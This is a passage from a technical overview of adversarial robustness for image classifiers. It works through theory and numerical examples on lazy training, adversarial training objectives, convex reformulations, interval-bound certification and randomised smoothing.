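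The required width is polynomial in the number of pixels and in (n/τ)^(1/γ), where n is the number of images. If every two images are at least s apart and the attacker can move each by ρ, then γ can be as large as s(s − 2ρ). Random images in the setting of Zhang and colleagues are about 1.22 apart, which gives γ = 1.38 for ρ = 0.05. But if even two training images are 0.3 apart, γ drops to 0.06, which makes (n/τ)^(1/γ) about 10⁹⁵ for n = 50,000 and τ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues note that one can leave such images out of the training set and accept errors on them.

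### Why staying near the start can prevent robustness

Theorists call training that barely moves the weights "lazy". *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that such training can leave a network vulnerable to very small adversarial perturbations. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights. For an image of length 1 with d coordinates, the output is of order 1, but its gradient with respect to the image has length of order √d. A step of length proportional to 1/√d along or against the gradient is therefore enough to change the output's sign. The gradient hardly changes over such a short distance, so the attacker needs only one step.

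The theorem covers every network in which each unit's weight vector has moved by at most a constant divided by √m. It applies however the network was trained, so adversarial training does not help if the weights stay in this region. With high probability over the starting weights, an attacker can cause errors on at least 90% of images.

The theorem requires the width m to be above d^2.4 and below exp(d^0.24), up to unspecified constants. If these constants are 1, no width meets both conditions until d is about three million, far more than the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. However, the experiments support the conclusion for smaller inputs. Robust accuracy dropped sharply at perturbations of about the predicted size and rose when the weights could move further.

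Wang and colleagues suggest that the existence assumption of Gao and colleagues may be false. It seems more likely that the robust networks exist but lie further from initialization. The radius that Gao and colleagues need depends on the data and may grow with d. The exponential width they need also exceeds the upper limit in the lazy-training theorem. The robust networks that Zhang and colleagues construct can also lie outside the lazy region. Each weight vector may move, relative to its starting length, by an amount proportional to m^(−1/6), much more than the m^(−1/2) that the lazy-training theorem allows.

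### Networks that learn robust features

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, studied a network whose weights move far from their starting point during training. In their images, a few patches carry a strong feature of the correct class, many carry a weak one, and all contain noise. The attacker can change each coordinate enough to cancel a weak feature but not a strong one. The network has two layers and a smoothed ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, grows like z³ just above zero and becomes linear for larger inputs.

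Because of the cubic part, the weight on a feature initially grows at a rate that depends on the sum of the cubed strengths of its patches. In one of the paper's simulations, an image has one strong patch of strength 2 and 15 weak patches of strength 1, so the sum is 8 for the strong feature and 15 for the weak one. Under ordinary training, the network therefore learns the weak feature first. Once that feature is enough to classify the training images, the loss gradient almost vanishes and the strong feature stays largely unlearned.

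An attacker with ε = 1.2 can cancel the weak patches but can only reduce the strong one to 0.8. Under this attack, the sums are about 0.5 for the strong feature and zero for the weak one. The training attack does not have this effect at first, because it takes a single gradient step and the gradient is small while the weights are small. The network therefore starts by learning the weak feature, as in ordinary training. Once its weights are large enough for the attack to reach full strength, the weak feature stops growing and the strong one overtakes it. In the simulation, this happened after about 150 passes through the data, and robust accuracy was zero until then.

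Li and Li prove that, for patches of sufficiently high dimension, the trained network very probably classifies every training image, and almost every new image, correctly under every perturbation in the box. This is much stronger than convergence to a stationary point, and it does not require an exact attack. But the proof relies on knowing in advance which features survive an attack. In this data model a single gradient step finds the damaging direction, whereas one-step training on real images can collapse. Li and Li list deeper networks and multi-step attacks as future work.

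They also ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Adversarially trained networks learned more of the robust features and fewer of the non-robust ones. This supports the theory only moderately, because the test images for the robust features were built from the internal representation of an adversarially trained network.

### How slowly ordinary training approaches the best margin

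Ordinary training can also lead to the most robust network possible, but extremely slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved this for gradient descent on a network with two ReLU units,

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

and two training points, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label 1. The loss is exp(−yf(x)), and there is no attacker during training. The robust margin is the smallest change to a training point that alters the network's answer. It is largest, at 1, when the answer changes at x = 0.

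Once the network classifies both points correctly, each unit eventually responds to only one of them. The answer then changes at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows only like ln t, where t is the number of updates, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores grow. The margin therefore approaches 1 at a rate of 1/ln t for almost all starting weights that classify both points correctly.

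Suppose the numerator settles at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The margin then takes roughly 220,000 updates to come within 0.05 of its best value, and about 5 billion to come within 0.025. With a common random initialisation that sets the biases to zero, the margin starts at its best value and training first makes it worse.

The slow rate matters only if one needs almost the largest possible margin. A network with x* = 0.05 already withstands every perturbation smaller than 0.95. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to converge no faster, but they have not proved this. They also give no rate for adversarial training, in which the attacked points would change as the network changes.

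### A reflected loss on separable data

The wide-network theorems take the attack as given, but *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) analyses both the attack and the training. It considers a two-layer network of any width with leaky ReLU units, which have slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope α > 0 for negative ones. Training changes only the first layer. A linear classifier can separate the two classes with margin γ, and the attacker can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to ν, which is smaller than γ.

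The trainer minimises the usual loss log(1 + exp(−m)), where the score m is positive for a right answer. The attacker maximises the reflected loss, −log(1 + exp(m)). Both losses fall as m rises, so an exact attack would choose the same perturbation for either, but their gradients differ in size. At m = 3, the usual loss has a slope of −0.05 in m, while the reflected loss has a slope of −0.95. PGD with plain gradient steps therefore moves much faster with the reflected loss when it starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and confidently. PGD that uses only the sign of the gradient takes the same steps with either loss.

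The reflected loss is also concave in the score, which makes it possible to prove that the attack converges. The leaky ReLU units make the score non-linear in the image, but the proof uses a bound, β, on how far the score can depart from linear within the attacker's reach. If some perturbation fools the network by more than β, PGD finds one that gives the wrong label at least about half the probability that the best perturbation does. That probability may be only a quarter, so PGD may not fool the network, but the training loss there is still about 0.29 or more, which is enough to be useful for training.

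The proof for training resembles the classical one for the perceptron, an early linear classifier. Even after an attack, the separating direction classifies each image correctly with margin γ − ν, so updates on poorly classified images keep turning the weights towards it. Training needs a number of updates proportional to 1/[α²τ²(γ − ν)²] to reduce the share of new images on which some attack succeeds by β to 2τ. With γ = 1, the factor 1/(γ − ν)² is 4 for ν = 0.5 and 100 for ν = 0.9.

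Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that data of this kind do not require a neural network. The bound also becomes infinite for ordinary ReLU, where α = 0. Unless the network is linear, the guarantee does not cover attacks that succeed by less than β. A corollary makes β as small as one likes by shrinking the fixed outer weights, but this shrinks every score in the same proportion, so the guarantee still misses the same attacks. In Mianjy and Arora's experiments, reflecting the loss made no significant difference to the trained networks' performance.

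### Different objectives for attacker and trainer

As the earlier example with three classes showed, an exact attack on cross-entropy can miss a perturbation that fools the network. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that the problem can become worse as the number of classes grows. Here is a version of their example with four classes:

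| Perturbation | Probability of the correct label | Other three labels | Cross-entropy | Best wrong score minus correct score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 1.35 | −0.04 | right |
| B | 0.48 | 0.50, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.73 | +0.04 | wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy again chooses A. With K classes, a correct answer requires the correct label to have a probability of at least 1/K, so its cross-entropy is at most log K. A wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least log 2. The two ranges overlap between 0.69 and 1.39 for four classes, and between 0.69 and 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. An exact attack can miss a wrong answer only if the maximum cross-entropy lies in this overlap.

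Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong label, the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises that label's score minus the correct label's score, then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If the search is exact, the result fools the network whenever any perturbation in S can. The trainer still minimises cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation. The game is called "non-zero-sum" because the attacker no longer maximises the same quantity that the trainer minimises.

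They write that using cross-entropy for both players "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". This is too strong, because the guarantee for an exact maximum below log 2 still holds. The maximum divided by log 2 is also an upper bound on the worst-case error, so it is sensible to minimise it. Giving the two players different objectives tightens the bound, because the cross-entropy at the attacker's new choice cannot exceed the maximum but is still at least log 2 whenever an attack succeeds. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), repeats the argument that using cross-entropy for both players is a fundamental flaw.

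Giving the attacker and the trainer different objectives also removes the reason for holding the perturbation fixed during the update. Suppose the attacker maximises −(δ − θ)² and the trainer minimises δ². The attacker chooses δ = θ, so the trainer's loss is θ², which has slope 2θ, but the gradient in θ with δ fixed is zero. The difference is the term for the attacker's response, which drops out in Danskin's theorem but remains here. The guarantee of Robey and colleagues concerns exact solutions of the two problems and does not establish that training with a fixed perturbation reaches them.

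They call the attack BETA and the training method BETA-AT. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and "best" means the checkpoint that did best on held-out images:

| Training method (accuracy in %) | Clean, best | PGD with 40 steps, best | PGD with 40 steps, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
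| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 | 47.76 | 42.92 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

BETA-AT's clearest benefit is that it loses little robustness late in training, so it seems to avoid robust overfitting. The size of this benefit is uncertain, because PGD training lost 6.5 points under the 40-step attack but only 1.7 under APGD. At their best checkpoints, PGD training and BETA-AT with the same number of steps are almost equal under APGD. BETA also has to run an attack for each of an image's nine wrong labels, so it computes about nine times as many attack gradients.

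When BETA was used with 30 steps to test nine leading networks on RobustBench, the accuracies it measured were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's. An existing version of APGD that also targets wrong labels was at least as strong on all nine.

### Turning the training problem into a convex one

For two-layer ReLU networks, adversarial training can avoid both the attack and gradient descent on a non-convex loss. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) builds on Pilanci and Ergen's reformulation of ordinary training. On a fixed set of n images, a ReLU unit is on for some images and off for the others, and only finitely many such patterns are possible. Within one pattern, the unit's output is linear in its weights. The reformulated problem gives each pattern its own weights and requires them to produce that pattern. This problem is convex if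 the loss is. With a penalty on large weights, it has the same minimum as the original problem, provided the network is wide enough, and a width of n + 1 always suffices.

For adversarial training, Bai and colleagues require each unit to keep its pattern under every perturbation in the box. A unit with weights v that is on for image x must satisfy

v · x ≥ ε‖v‖₁

For x = (1, 0.2) and ε = 0.3, a unit with weights w = (1, −1) passes because w·x = 0.8 is more than ε‖w‖₁ = 0.6. A unit with weights (1, −3) fails because 0.4 is less than 1.2, so the attacker can switch it off. If no unit can switch, the score is linear in the perturbation throughout the box, and the worst perturbation has a formula, as for a linear classifier. A convex solver can then find the global minimum.

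The constraints keep kinks out of the interior of S by excluding networks whose units switch on or off there, so the minimum is an upper bound on the lowest robust loss that a two-layer network can reach. For the network the solver returns, the attacker's maximum is exact, so a low enough loss proves robustness on the training images.

The main obstacle is the number of patterns. For 50,000 images with 3,072 independent coordinates, the general bound on this number is about 10⁵⁰⁶⁰. In practice, Bai and colleagues use a random sample of patterns, which removes the guarantee of a global minimum over all patterns. In a test of ordinary training on 40 points in the plane, with at most 11,239 patterns, sampling more than 128 of them brought little further improvement. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) extends the convex approach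 to polynomial activations.

### Interval bounds

The simplest certificate for a trained network comes from tracking a box of inputs through its layers. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives the rule for each layer. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum is calculated from the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The highest value is calculated from the opposite limits. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

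Take the network with score

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

where a positive score means the correct label, and the image x = (1, 0.5), whose score is 1:

| Quantity | Limits for ε = 0.2 | Limits for ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| First unit, after ReLU | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| Second unit, after ReLU | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 1.1 |
| Score, from interval bounds | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 2.1 |
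| Score, true range | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

For ε = 0.2 the lower bound is positive, which proves that no perturbation in the box changes the answer. For ε = 0.3 the network is still robust, but the interval bound is too loose to prove it. The bound combines the lowest value of the first unit, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with the highest value of the second, which requires x₁ = 1.3, even though both units receive the same x₁.

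A method that needs more computation splits the problem into cases. If the second unit is on, the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If it is off, the score is the first unit's output, which is at least 0.9. Both are positive, so the network is robust for ε = 0.3 as well. Each unit that can switch may double the number of cases, and the worst-case running time of exact verifiers grows exponentially with the size of the network.

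Both calculations use only the final weights, so it does not matter how well the training attack worked or whether training converged.

Training still affects how often a certificate exists. De Palma (2026) writes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers cannot certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite steady progress in the algorithms. Certified training therefore minimises an upper bound on the robust loss. In the example with ε = 0.2, the loss at the interval bound is log(1 + exp(−0.2)) = 0.598, while the true robust loss is 0.437. The bound is an explicit function of the weights and computing it requires no attack, so the convergence theory for backpropagation through ReLU networks can apply to it directly.

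Interval bounds have worked best for training, although they are the loosest. De Palma attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity. Networks trained with them are easy to certify but classify clean images poorly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that the leading methods now combine interval bounds with adversarial training. One of them takes a weighted average of the score under PGD and the lower bound on the score. In the example, the score under PGD is 0.6 and the lower bound is 0.2, so equal weights give a score of 0.4 and a loss of 0.513. After training, a verifier that splits the problem into cases searches for the certificates.

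De Palma also trains such networks to match the internal features of an adversarially trained network. This improved the balance between clean and certified accuracy, and the new networks had far more certified robustness than the adversarially trained ones. But certifiable networks still classify clean images less accurately than adversarially trained networks.

Verification now has an annual competition with common file formats and hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Architecture still limits what can be verified. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certificates as a security measure, notes that methods using interval bounds and related relaxations have only recently begun to handle activations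 other than ReLU.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works with any architecture. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

σ · z(p)

can change it, where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

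The proof compares the cloud of noisy images around the original image with the cloud around the moved one. Moving the image moves its cloud by the same distance, so if that distance is small compared with σ, the two clouds largely overlap. The share of the cloud that receives the winning answer can therefore fall only by a limited amount. This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights or training. Training does affect p, however, and some researchers use adversarial training to raise it.

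The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and suits Euclidean perturbations best. The corners of the usual CIFAR-10 box with ε = 8/255 are at a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from the clean image. Certifying the whole box with σ = 0.5 would require a p of about 0.9998 under very heavy noise.

The certificate is also probabilistic, because one has to estimate p from samples. At 99.9% confidence, the certified radius is at most 1.5σ with 100 samples and 3.8σ with 100,000, even if every sample gives the same answer. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also identifies sampling as an obstacle to using the method on large datasets and architectures.

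Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the smoothed probabilities from the clean image in a single pass. They compare its predictions with sampled values on held-out images and subtract a safety margin from later predictions. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling method's, and after about 100,000 images the method had saved as much computation as its setup required.

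The faster certificate has a weaker guarantee. Sampling gives the stated confidence for any image, including one an attacker has chosen, whereas the safety margin gives it only on average over images drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones. An attacker could look for images on which the second network is overconfident, and the guarantee does not cover those.
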